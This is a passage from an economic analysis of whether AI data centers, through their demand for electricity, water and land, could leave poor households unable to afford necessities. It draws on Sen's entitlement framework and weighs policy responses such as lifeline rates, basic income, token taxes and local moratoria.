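A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $1,980 a year for electricity at the average residential price in July 2026, which EconoTimes gives as 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is 10 percent of an income of $20,000. The table shows how each estimate would change that bill. Increases in wholesale prices are halved to get retail ones, as in Kay and colleagues, and the Texas estimate is applied to the whole year.

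| Estimate | Change in yearly bill | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues, capacity doubles | $47 to $69 lower | −0.2 to −0.3% |
| Ryu and Hiatt, capacity doubles | $12 higher | 0.1% |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania, 2020–25 | $18 higher | 0.1% |
| MIT, 2010–24 | $42 higher | 0.2% |
| Kay and colleagues, United States in 2025 | $68 higher | 0.3% |
| Kay and colleagues, northern Virginia in 2025 | $148 higher | 0.7% |
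| Kay and colleagues, United States in 2028 | $122 higher | 0.6% |
| PJM, half of the first jump in capacity prices | $110 higher | 0.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, Texas in 2030 | $177 higher | 0.9% |
| HEC Paris, worst-hit states without new plants | $198 to $396 higher | 1 to 2% |

Whether these increases cause an entitlement failure depends on the cost of the household's other necessities. If those cost $17,800 a year, the household has $220 to spare and can absorb every increase in the table except the upper part of the last range, though with almost nothing left over. If they cost $18,000, it has only $20 to spare, and even the MIT estimate would cause an entitlement failure.

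Data centers have therefore probably made electricity unaffordable for some American households that were already within a few dollars of being unable to pay for it, but very likely not for most poor households. A rent increase of $50 a month would strain a household's budget more than any of the effects in the table.

All of these estimates concern prices or average bills. Missed payments, disconnections and cold homes would be better evidence of entitlement failure, but they have many causes and were common long before the AI boom. In a 2020 federal survey, about a fifth of American households reported cutting back on or going without necessities such as food or medicine to pay an energy bill. To attribute hardship to data centers, researchers would have to show that it has grown since then, and grown most where data centers raised prices.

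The survey also shows why counting disconnections would leave out some entitlement failures. A family that skips meals to pay for electricity has suffered an entitlement failure in Sen's sense, because it can't afford enough food and electricity together, but its electricity account would show no sign of this.

### How much could a data center pay?

Although the effects so far are small, households could still lose a real bidding war for electricity. Zhu's figures from the discussion of wages allow a rough comparison. An H100 chip rents for about $2 an hour and draws up to 700 watts. Assuming cooling and other equipment use the same amount again, one MWh runs a chip for about 714 hours, which brings in roughly $1,400. An American household pays about $183 for the same amount of electricity.

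Once a company has bought its chips, it could in principle keep running them until power cost nearly $1,400 per MWh. At that price, the household with an income of $20,000 would have to spend three-quarters of it to use as much electricity as before. Even 1 MWh a year, enough for a refrigerator and some lights, would cost nearly $1,400.

A company deciding whether to build a new data center can't afford to pay nearly as much for electricity, because most of the $2 rent per chip-hour has to cover the chips and the building. If it expects a profit of 20 cents per chip-hour, an increase of about $140 per MWh would wipe that out. That increase is still much larger than the average wholesale price in Zhou and colleagues' model, which rises from $26 to $38 per MWh. Electricity would have to become several times more expensive before its price alone stopped companies from building, unless competition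 had already cut the rent on chips.

Wholesale electricity prices sometimes rise above what a data center could profitably pay. In Texas, they can reach $5,000 per MWh when power is scarce. A data center paying the hourly price would then save money by switching off, while a household on a fixed rate could keep using power at its usual price. The fixed rate protects the household from being outbid by a much richer buyer when prices are highest, as long as the household's retailer stays in business.

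### When the grid is full

When power lines are at capacity, a new customer sometimes can't get connected at any price. In Ireland, data centers used 21 percent of metered electricity in 2023, up from 5 percent in 2015. When capacity around Dublin ran short, the grid operator largely stopped offering connections to new data centers there. Households that already had a connection kept it, even if a technology company would have paid more for the capacity. Irish households pay some of the highest electricity prices in Europe, but much of that is due to reliance on gas and the cost of running a grid for a small, scattered population.

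Unlike the laborers of Bengal, who had no claim on rice that somebody else could pay more for, households already connected to the grid have a protected claim on electricity. That protection doesn't cover people who are not yet connected. In 2022, developers in parts of west London learned that large housing projects might have to wait until the 2030s for enough power, partly because data centers had reserved much of the spare capacity. Engineers later found room for many of the smaller projects. Nobody had outbid the people who would have lived in the delayed homes, and their loss would not have appeared in electricity bills.

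## Are data centers taking land and water from people who need them?

Water, like grid capacity in west London, often goes to users through permits, contracts and old legal claims, so people can lose it even if its price doesn't change. Land is more like grain in the boom town, because owners usually sell to whoever pays most.

### How much water do data centers use?

A user *withdraws* water by taking it from a river, aquifer or pipe, and *consumes* the part that doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Many data centers consume water directly, by evaporating it to cool their servers, and indirectly, through the power plants that supply their electricity.

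Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026) puts direct water consumption by American data centers at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year, with a projected 60 to 110 billion by 2030. Estimates of indirect consumption differ more. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's figure for 2023 is 211 billion gallons, while the consultancy Bluefield Research gives 54 billion for 2025. The table compares these figures with the yearly averages for farms and public water systems in the US Geological Survey's *Water Use Across the Conterminous United States, Water Years 2010–20*.

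| Use in the United States | Billion gallons consumed a year | Compared with irrigation |
|---|---|---|
| Crop irrigation | 27,600 | 100% |
| Public water systems | 1,540 | 5.6% |
| Data centers, indirect (higher estimate) | 211 | 0.8% |
| Data centers, indirect (lower estimate) | 54 | 0.2% |
| Data centers, direct, now | 17–19 | 0.06–0.07% |
| Data centers, direct, 2030 | 60–110 | 0.2–0.4% |

Hydroelectric dams may explain much of the gap between the two indirect estimates, because researchers disagree about how much reservoir evaporation to attribute to electricity. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) shows that one method gives 84 liters per kilowatt-hour of American hydropower and another gives 4.3. The lower figure leaves out water that would have evaporated before the dam existed, and divides the rest between electricity and the reservoir's other uses, such as irrigation.

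Masanet also combined the lowest and highest assumptions in published studies of American data centers. The resulting estimates of direct and indirect water consumption in 2030 range from about 107 billion gallons to 2.6 trillion, a 24-fold difference. The higher figure is hard to believe, partly because it relies on power plant data from the late 1990s. But even the lower figure is many times what data centers now consume directly.

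The research firm Rystad Energy expects data centers' direct water consumption worldwide to rise from 222 billion liters in 2025 to as much as 644 billion in 2030, Down To Earth reports. A United Nations University study, summarized in UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), estimates that the water footprint of data centers' electricity will be 9.3 trillion liters in 2030, equal to the basic domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa.

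That comparison allows each person only about 20 liters a day, and irrigation worldwide consumes more than a hundred times as much water as the data centers would. It is also weak evidence about entitlements. People in Sub-Saharan Africa who lack water mostly lack pipes, pumps and money, which closing a data center in Virginia would not provide.

### Why small totals can still strain a town

Water is heavy and expensive to move, so a surplus in one river basin rarely helps another. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026) collects figures for 65 facilities, most of them reported by Google and Microsoft. Withdrawals ranged from 270 to 3.9 million gallons a day, with a median of 121,000, nearly seven times what a large office building uses. Of all the water withdrawn, 76 percent was fit to drink.

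The typical facility consumed 74 percent of the water it withdrew, compared with about 12 percent for American public water supplies as a whole. Comparing a data center's withdrawals with those of households can therefore understate its effect. APM Research Lab cites an estimate that Microsoft's data center in Goodyear, Arizona, uses 56 million gallons a year, as much as 670 local households. But much of the water households use indoors goes down the drain, and a city can treat and reuse it.

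James (2026) reports in *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* that about two in three of the 809 data center projects now planned in the United States are in places already short of water.

A water system needs enough capacity for the hottest day of the year, when evaporative cooling uses the most water. Cooley and Shimabuku report that a data center can use 3 to 30 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day, whereas a hospital usually uses less than 3 times as much. Danelski describes research at the University of California, Riverside, which found that data centers could need 697 million to 1.45 billion gallons a day of additional peak capacity by about 2030.

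Suppose a data center with the median withdrawal has a peak ten times its average, so that it needs 1.2 million gallons a day of capacity. If each gallon of daily capacity costs $15 to build, the total is about $18 million. In a town of 5,000 households, this is roughly $3,600 each, or $120 a year over 30 years before interest. Households pay nothing extra if the developer covers the cost, but the Water Foundation warns that they can end up paying it. Water bills could rise even where there is plenty of water.

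Companies can cool servers with air and use almost no water, but this usually takes more electricity. As *Data center cooling choices shift water impacts across the grid* (2026) explains, power plants may then consume more water, possibly in a different river basin. Masanet thinks this tradeoff may weaken. Some new AI servers can use cooling liquid as warm as 45°C, and outside air can cool the liquid to that temperature in most climates for most of the year.

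### Who gets water in a drought?

American states regulate water consumption, and each can make its own rules, as ITIF's *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) notes. In much of the West, older water rights take priority, so during a drought the holder of the oldest right takes a full share before the next holder gets any. Most city households have no water right of their own and depend on a utility, which may also have contracted to supply a data center. In parts of the West, as in Australia, holders can sell or lease their rights.

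Suppose a river normally provides 100 units of water. A farm with a right from 1910 takes 60, and a city with a right from 1970 takes 40, of which households use 30 and a data center 10. In a drought the river provides only 80. The farm still takes 60, which leaves the city with 20.

| Arrangement | Farm | Data center | Households |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data center | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| City cuts all its customers by the same percentage | 60 | 5 | 15 |
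| City must honor the data center's contract in full | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Data center buys 10 units of the farm's right | 50 | 10 | 20 |

The price of water is the same in every row. If households need at least 12 units, they suffer an entitlement failure only when the city has to honor the data center's contract in full. They lose nothing if the data center buys its water from the farm. Real sales are more complicated because some of the water a farm withdraws flows back to other users.

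Arizona's cities could face a cut of this kind because the canal that brings them Colorado River water has lower priority than older users in California. *Data centers use water responsibly*, by state legislators Carbone and Wilmeth, cites official estimates that cities could lose 20 to 57 percent of their allotments. Officials would make the cut by delivering less water, without any other buyer having to outbid the cities.

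### Disputes over water

Researchers do not blame data centers for the water cuts Arizona faces, according to Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026). The advocacy group Ceres estimates that data centers around Phoenix use about 385 million gallons a year and could eventually use 3.8 billion. Grist calculates that even the larger amount would equal only about 1 percent of household use there. Farming still uses about 35 percent of the metropolitan area's water, and industrial use has been level for several years. Sarah Porter, a water policy expert at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that Ceres's study had major flaws.

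Ceres is more concerned about power plants, whose water use for Arizona's data centers could reach 14.5 billion gallons a year. Many of these plants are in rural areas, where they may draw on the same shrinking aquifers as household wells. Porter worries that a city may commit water to a data center and then have none to offer a later employer. Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale have responded by capping industrial water use unless a company brings extra water. In Tucson, the city council rejected a data center called Project Blue after protests. Its developer then promised a cooling system that consumes no water, and won approval from the county.

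In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used about 355 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. The public learned this only because a newspaper requested the records and the city, which had sued to keep them secret, dropped the suit in 2022. Google agreed to pay for improvements to the water system. The figure shows how much of a town's water one company can use, but it isn't evidence that residents had too little.

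Residents of Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay, ran short of fresh water during a drought in 2023. The city's reservoirs nearly emptied, and the utility mixed salty river water into the supply. Google was planning a data center nearby that would have used 7.6 million liters a day. Protesters linked the data center to the shortage, but Google had not built it yet, so it could not have been the cause. Google later switched the design to air cooling. It also abandoned a water-cooled design in Santiago, Chile, after a court partly revoked the project's permit in 2024.

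A dispute in California's Imperial Valley comes closest to direct competition between AI and food production for water. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing wants to build a $10 billion data center that would use 287 million gallons of Colorado River water a year, according to TechSpot's *California's largest AI data center is suing for access* (2026). The local irrigation district refused to supply the water, and the developer sued. The developer proposes to take the water from farmland. It has leased 160 acres that it would stop irrigating, according to IT之家's *加州最大AI数据中心开发商索要河水遭拒，将供水机构告上法庭* (2026).

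The developer argues that total water use would not rise. *An AI data center project for western Kansas might use less water* (Moore, 2026) reports that backers of that project expect it to use much less water than irrigated farming. In the Imperial Valley, however, leasing land does not give the developer a right to water, because the district holds all of it in trust for the public. Critics fear that if private deals can move water to data centers, more farmers will stop growing crops. Landowners would be paid for this, but farm workers and equipment dealers would not. Their loss of income would be what Sen called derived destitution. The county's unemployment rate was already 17.6 percent in June.

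Price alone would not protect the valley's farms. At the chip rents used earlier to compare bids for electricity, the 330-megawatt data center would bring in about $4 billion a year at full load, or more than $4 million per acre-foot of water (about 326,000 gallons). A hay farmer earns a few hundred dollars per acre-foot. The company could outbid every farm in the valley, but it wants only 0.03 percent of the district's water. Bowbrick's objection about Bengal does apply here, because a buyer can be extremely rich and still not use enough to leave others without.

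### Land for buildings and land for power

Data centers themselves take up little land. The Water Foundation counts nearly 3,000 in development in the United States. Even if each occupied 600 acres, which is probably far more than average, they would cover 1.8 million acres, or about half a percent of the country's 380 million acres of cropland.

Data centers can sharply raise land prices where they cluster. In Northern Virginia, sites with access to power have sold for millions of dollars an acre, hundreds of times the price of ordinary farmland in the state. In 2025 Amazon paid a homebuilder about $700 million for roughly 190 acres in Prince William County on which the builder had once planned several hundred houses. The sale benefited the builder but removed a possible supply of houses for people looking for a home there.

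High land prices do little to deter data center developers. In Buckeye, a suburb of Phoenix, a developer is putting a $20 billion complex on 2,000 acres, or $10 million an acre. Paying an extra $1 million per acre would raise the cost by only a tenth. Grist reports that the complex replaces a stalled development of around 2,000 homes. The mayor says it will use less water than the homes would have. But Arizona has stopped Buckeye from permitting new development that relies on groundwater, so it isn't clear that anyone would have built the homes.

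The effect on farming depends on who owns the farm. *Data center boom threatens Texas agriculture industry* (Lozano Carver, 2026) describes Cheyenne Buerger, a Texas farmer whose landlord sold 600 acres to a buyer acting for a Google data center. Buerger had 60 days to finish his crop and leave. The owner took the better offer, as the Highland landlords did, and Buerger had no say. But he still had thousands of acres of family land, unlike most Highland tenants. Such sales may become more common. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a finding that 87 percent of existing American data centers are in urban areas, but more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas.

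Generating electricity for data centers may take more land than the buildings do. The United Nations University study estimates that data centers' power will have a land footprint of 14,500 square kilometers in 2030, counting energy infrastructure and supply chains. That is less than 0.1 percent of the area of the world's cropland, and much of it need not be farmland. The land and water footprints depend heavily on the source of power. Replacing coal with bioenergy, for example, increases the land footprint a hundredfold on average and the water footprint more than thirtyfold.

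Solar farms need much less land than bioenergy. At the 10 watts per square meter assumed earlier, about 10,800 square kilometers of solar farms could generate all the electricity that data centers worldwide are likely to use in 2030. A farmer who leases out a field for solar panels keeps ownership of the land, collects rent, and may be able to graze sheep under the panels. But a tenant who was growing crops on that field loses the use of it and receives none of the rent.

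### Who lost access, and how?

| Case | Who lost what | How | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haskell County, Texas | A tenant farmer lost 600 acres | Purchase | His family's own land |
| Prince William County and Buckeye | Home buyers lost planned houses | Purchase and rezoning | Homes elsewhere, perhaps at higher prices |
| Imperial Valley | Nobody so far | District refused to supply water | Air cooling, for the data center |
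| The Dalles | No documented household loss | Utility contract | New water sources |
| Montevideo | Households lost drinkable tap water | Drought | Bottled water, for those who could afford it |

Only Montevideo's households clearly lost access to a necessity, and no data center caused that. The government cut taxes on bottled water and helped poorer families buy it, which is the kind of transfer that can prevent an entitlement failure. In the other cases, either people fear a shortage that has not happened, or the people who lost out had alternatives.

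The lost houses are the hardest case to judge because eviction counts leave out people who would have rented homes that were never built. If data centers keep taking sites where housing is already scarce, higher rents could cause an entitlement failure for poor tenants, but a few displaced projects are not enough to show that this has happened.

### How big would AI have to become to threaten the food supply?

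Suppose the American food supply is in trouble once data centers take a tenth of the water that irrigation consumes, or a tenth of cropland. Assume that all the water comes from irrigation and that each kilowatt-hour still needs as much water as it does now. For land, assume that solar panels supply all the power and that developers put them only on cropland.

*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030, a growth rate of about 22.5 percent a year. The last column of the table shows how long growth at that rate, starting from 2024, would take to reach the threshold.

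| What counts | Use now | Growth needed | Electricity by then | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect water, higher estimate | 229 billion gallons | 12-fold | 2,300 TWh | 12 |
| Direct and indirect water, lower estimate | 72 billion gallons | 38-fold | 7,400 TWh | 18 |
| Direct water only | 18 billion gallons | 154-fold | 29,500 TWh | 25 |
| Cropland under solar panels | 0.5 million acres | 70-fold | 13,500 TWh | 21 |

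In every row except the first, data centers would need more electricity than the whole United States used in 2024 (about 4,100 TWh), so electricity would probably become very expensive long before food did. The 12-year figure is too pessimistic because it is calculated as if reservoir evaporation grew with AI. Air cooling and wind and solar power would also reduce the water needed per kilowatt-hour.

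Crossing the threshold would not by itself cause hunger in the United States. Farms that irrigate produce about half the value of American crops, so losing a tenth of their water might cut output by 5 percent. The United States grows roughly a quarter of the calories in the world's four main crops. If American output of those crops also fell by 5 percent, world supply would drop by about 1.25 percent, and prices would rise by about 8 percent under Roberts and Schlenker's approximation. Losing a tenth of American cropland would cut world supply by about 2.5 percent and raise prices by about 17 percent.

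Farmers would probably give up low-value crops such as hay first, which would reduce the harm. A small, dry country that depends on one river could have trouble much sooner. But even the larger loss in the United States would remove only half as much food from the world market as the American ethanol mandate does, before counting the animal feed that distillers return.

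## What protects people when the market does not, and would it last?

Even a large price rise causes an entitlement failure only if no transfer or rule makes up for it (link 5). Governments facing famine have brought in food, set some aside or given people money to buy it, often because they feared what voters or rioters would do otherwise. Data centers have already prompted modern versions of most of these responses.

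### Bringing in more

In the summer of 1998, floods covered about two-thirds of Bangladesh and destroyed much of the rice crop. The government had legalized private rice imports a few years earlier, and traders brought in several times as much rice from India as officials distributed. This kept prices down, and no famine followed, unlike in 1974. Imports were only part of the reason, since the poorest families also received public rations and many others borrowed to buy food.

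*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026) reports that a company can build a data center in one to two years, but connecting a new power plant to the grid takes five years on average, and a major transmission line can take ten. If work on a data center and a new power plant to supply it starts on the same day, households may have to share the existing plants with the data center for three or four years.

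Using less electricity elsewhere can be quicker. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite studies suggesting that efficient buildings, coordinated home batteries and better use of existing lines could make room for about 260 gigawatts of new demand. That is more than the 166 gigawatts of extra demand that American utilities expected over five years in 2024, but nobody has tried these measures on close to that scale.

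Companies can also supply their own power. In January 2026 PJM created a faster route to connection for data centers that pay for new generation. This reduces competition for the power that households use, but competition for the inputs to power generation remains. A company that builds its own gas plant, for example, joins the long queue for turbines.

### Setting some aside

Britain rationed food during the Second World War. Although there was less food per person, people were on the whole better nourished, and life expectancy in England and Wales rose by almost seven years during the 1940s. Sen credits the sharing of food and medical care. Penicillin and full employment must have helped too.

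Suppose the boom town's government rations food by giving everyone the right to buy 0.8 rations at the old price of 1 coin each. That takes up 80 of the 100 rations, and the 120 coins people have left push the price of the other 20 up to 6 coins each. The laborers get enough to eat however rich the town workers become. But a seller who can get 6 coins for a ration has a strong reason to hide it from the officials who want it for 1, so the scheme needs good enforcement.

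Electricity is easier to ration than rice, because utilities meter every customer and nobody can hide much of it. Many utilities offer a *lifeline rate*, a low price for a basic amount. If the household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month paid 10 cents each for the first 300 instead of 18.31 cents, it would save about $300 a year, enough to cancel out every increase estimated earlier except the upper end of the worst case.

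The data centers that can outbid households for electricity could easily afford to fund this discount. Giving it to a fifth of American households would cost about $7.8 billion a year, or about $12 for each megawatt-hour that data centers are expected to use in 2030. At the chip rents used earlier, the price of electricity would have to rise by about $140 per megawatt-hour to wipe out the profit on a new data center.

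Many households needed help before the recent price increases. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that 24 percent could not pay an electricity bill in full in 2024, and that the share struggling to meet their energy needs rose from 27 percent in 2020 to 33 percent. Data centers are unlikely to be the main reason, because electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation in those years.

Rules can also determine who loses power or water in an emergency. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires new customers that draw at least 75 megawatts to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off when supply runs short. PJM plans something similar for large customers that don't supply their own generation. California law has ranked domestic use as the highest use of water since 1943, although this doesn't automatically override older rights. In the earlier drought example, a strict household-first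 rule would give households all 20 of the city's units and the data center none.

Zoning does less for people who need land. A town that bars data centers from a field stops their developers from bidding for it, but doesn't build any homes there.

### Paying people so that they can buy

Three years of drought ruined harvests in the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s. The state offered hard manual work at a low wage to anyone who turned up, and by May 1973 nearly five million people were building roads and reservoirs. Their wages let them buy grain, which gave traders a reason to bring it in, and very few people starved. A national law in 2005 guaranteed rural households 100 days of such work a year.

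Public works fail as relief if wages don't keep up with food prices. In March 1847, Ireland's public works employed more than 700,000 people, but a laborer's pay often couldn't feed his family, and many were too weak to earn even that. The government switched to free soup, which reached about three million people a day that July. The soup kitchens worked, but the government closed them within months, and the famine went on for years.

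An employment guarantee could survive automation, since the value of relief work never had to cover its cost. But if machines could do every job more cheaply, the work would mainly deter people who didn't need the money from applying. A *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone, would spare recipients the pointless work.

The main danger is that the payment loses its value. Iran began paying nearly all its residents about $45 a month in 2010, then left the sum unchanged for more than a decade while prices rose several times over. Linking a payment to prices or wages may not be enough. In the earlier example, machines multiply labor a hundredfold and technology becomes four times better. Total income rises 100-fold and the price of a basket of necessities rises from 5 coins to 54.5, but the wage ends up unchanged. The table shows what happens to a basic income of 5 coins under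 different rules.

| Payment rises with | Payment afterward | Baskets it buys |
|---|---|---|
| The price of general goods | 5 | 0.09 |
| Wages | 5 | 0.09 |
| The cost of the basket | 54.5 | 1 |
| Total income | 500 | 9.2 |

At the start, giving every worker 5 coins takes 35 percent of total income. Afterward, buying everyone the much more expensive basket takes only about 4 percent. If the economy grows this much, people will go without necessities only because nobody makes the owners of machines and land share a small part of their income.

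### Korinek's three options

Korinek proposed three long-run policies for an economy in which people and machines compete for fixed factors of production. One is a subsistence income, which gives people enough to live on. Better technology can reduce its cost by making necessities cheaper.

Another protection is a *human reservation*, which gives people restricted property rights over some resources. If a family had a right to a plot of land that machines could never buy, the price of other land would matter much less to the family. In Sen's terms, this is a form of trade-independent security if the plot provides what the family needs. Without the restriction on sales, a poor family might sell the plot in a bad year.

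Governments can also undo reservations. In 1887 the United States Congress began dividing Native American reservations into individual plots and opening the "surplus" to settlers. By 1934, Native Americans had lost about 90 million of their 138 million acres.

The last option is to *steer progress*, for example toward crops that need less land or machines that need less power. Governments can influence technology, as they did by requiring refiners to use ethanol, but that policy made food more expensive. A subsistence income can start as soon as a government has the money, whereas research might take decades to help. Governments can reserve land quickly by law, but they have to take it from other uses. The three options therefore work better together than as alternatives.

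### Who pays, and out of what?

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares ways to fund such payments. In its framework, production needs physical equipment and thinking to direct it, and either people or AI can do the thinking. Once AI can do all the thinking, copies of the software become abundant and the supply of equipment limits production. The owners of chips, robots and other equipment then receive nearly all income, while the shares going to workers and to AI software fall toward zero.

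A *token tax* is a charge on each unit of text that an AI model processes. It could reduce inequality at first, perhaps by more than a tax on capital, because so few people own AI software. But its revenue would shrink relative to the economy as software's share of income fell, and Growiec and colleagues rank it as the least effective policy in the long run.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for such a tax. Cloud companies already record how much customers use, so governments could check what AI companies owe. They could also collect the tax where people use AI, which would give poorer countries revenue even if the computers were abroad. Irwin and colleagues consider only the period when people are still the main consumers, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to.

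They would also exempt AI that businesses use to make other things, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would then miss the firms most likely to outbid people. A company that earns 100 and reinvests 98 might pay nothing on the AI it uses internally. General taxes on consumption have a similar gap. If shareholders spend the remaining 2, even a 50 percent tax on their spending raises at most 1, whereas a 20 percent tax on the company's income raises 20. By the survey's own account, consumption taxes could work well during the transition but might fail once machines absorb much of what the economy produces.

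Taxing capital or its income avoids this problem, but owners can move capital abroad, so countries may need to cooperate. Land cannot move, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. Less than 5 percent of income goes to natural resources today, which limits what a land tax can raise. But if machines drove up land rents and hurt tenants, the tax would also raise more revenue.

*Universal basic capital* would give everyone a share of the equipment itself, or at least of the income from it. Growiec and colleagues favor this because it changes who owns things and grows automatically with the capital stock. They insist that people must not be able to sell their shares. When Russia privatized state companies in the early 1990s, the government gave every citizen a voucher for shares in them, and many people quickly sold their vouchers for very little.

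The survey measures inequality, and its model contains no land or energy. It can therefore help a government choose between taxes but can't show whether the poorest person could still afford a home. It also assumes that people stay in control of AI and can make its owners pay.

### What governments have done about data centers

The United States offers an early test of whether people can make AI companies pay for the grid costs of their data centers. Other electricity customers were already covering some of those costs when most measures to prevent this began. An analysis cited by Rivera Rivota and colleagues found that customers in seven states served by the grid operator PJM were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects that connect data centers.

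| Measure | Does it bind? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tariffs for large users | Yes, once regulators approve them | Fewer speculative projects; effect on bills unclear |
| PJM's cap on capacity prices | Yes, temporarily | Clear savings, but no new plants |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | No | No clear savings |
| New York's moratorium | Yes, for up to a year | Too early to tell |
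| Local ballot measures of November 2026 | Mostly | Can stop local projects; too early for bills |

Oregon requires utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries. In Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power now makes large new data centers pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. Requests to connect in its area then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that the tariff deterred developers who were reserving power they might never need. The tariff also protects households if a data center closes early, but it does less about wholesale prices.

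The cap on PJM's capacity prices, which Pennsylvania's governor negotiated, has the clearest effect on bills. Without it, the price in one auction would have reached nearly $530 per megawatt per day instead of about $333. For a household that draws 2.5 kilowatts at the peak, the difference is about $180 a year if its supplier passes on the full cost. However, a cap weakens the incentive to build power plants, and PJM was already short of them.

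In March 2026 seven companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a pledge at the White House to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026). By late July, 23 governors and at least 187 companies had signed (Boak and Daly, *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, 2026). President Trump promised that bills would fall.

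The pledge has no penalties, and critics called the wider version toothless (Guillén, Wittenberg and Acharya, 2026, *Amid rising energy costs, Trump pushes data centers to pay more*). The pledge could still matter where state regulators write its terms into tariffs that companies must obey. In September the House of Representatives passed a bill to protect households from these costs. Analysts expected the bill to "largely reinforce" what states were already doing, and thought it unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterm elections (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

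Some states have halted large new projects. Delaware paused connections above 25 megawatts until it had a tariff for them. In July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. It covers projects above 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026) and lasts up to a year (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Maine's legislature approved a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it.

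Voters went further on November 3, siding with limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria, and in Wilmington, Ohio, they refused to rezone residential land for industry. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding. Ohio held 21 of the votes, and several of its towns banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

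A local ban can protect a town's land and water, but it does little for its electricity bills. If a developer moves to the next town on the same grid, wholesale prices rise just as much in both towns. The state commissions that approve electricity rates have more influence over bills. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Georgia's commission for the first time since 1996, after campaigns in which data centers' effect on bills was a major issue.

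### Does democracy prevent famine?

These votes resemble the elections in Sen's account of famine. He claims that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, because elections and a free press push the government to act early. During the Chinese famine of 1959–61, local officials exaggerated their harvests and no newspaper could correct them. At one point the government believed it had 100 million tons more grain than it did. India suffered repeated famines under British rule but has had none on the scale of Bengal's since independence.

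The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess tested part of this mechanism by comparing Indian states between 1958 and 1992. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with average newspaper circulation handed out about 1 percent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile handed out about 2.3 percent more. This fits Sen's theory, although states with more newspaper readers also differ in other ways.

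Sudan is the most serious counterexample to Sen's claim that famines don't happen in functioning democracies. In 1988, under an elected government, famine killed many thousands of people in the south, where militias allied with the army had raided villages and stolen cattle. War had prevented voting in much of the region, so the government had little reason to fear the victims' votes. Malawi also had an elected government in 2002, when hunger killed at least several hundred people after officials had sold off the grain reserve. Sen's defenders can reply that neither country was a functioning democracy, but if they count a famine as evidence of that, no famine could disprove the claim.

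There is good support for a weaker version of the claim, that democracies rarely let large numbers of their own voters starve in a sudden, visible crisis. They are much worse at preventing chronic hunger, as Sen himself stressed. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause more deaths every eight years than China's great famine had.

A gradual loss of access to housing or energy would look more like chronic hunger than famine. It is encouraging that voters acted against data centers while the effect on most household bills was still small. But they were opposing large, visible buildings that a town can refuse, and they would have no such target if wages fell slowly.

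### Would a state that lives on AI still need its citizens?

Some writers on AI fear an *intelligence curse*, named after the "resource curse" of countries that have oil or minerals but mostly poor citizens. Governments now pay for schools and hospitals partly because healthy, educated people pay more tax. If AI companies provided most of the revenue instead, governments would lose that reason to look after people. This adds a fiscal mechanism to Kulveit and colleagues' argument that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Rich countries are still far from depending on companies for most of their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country and 6.5 percent in the United States.

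Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, applies the same reasoning to elites. He argues that industrial countries built welfare states to prevent socialist revolution, and that AI and robots would free the rich from depending on everyone else. The rich would then have no incentive to support a basic income and might dismantle public education. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

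Evidence from oil states is mixed. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but this is wrong about Oman and Saudi Arabia. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who ruled for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

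Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion and used oil money to win people over. Equatorial Guinea's ruler faced no comparable movement. Saudi Arabia similarly announced about $130 billion of new spending in 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world. Rulers who don't need tax revenue may therefore still spend money on their people to prevent unrest.

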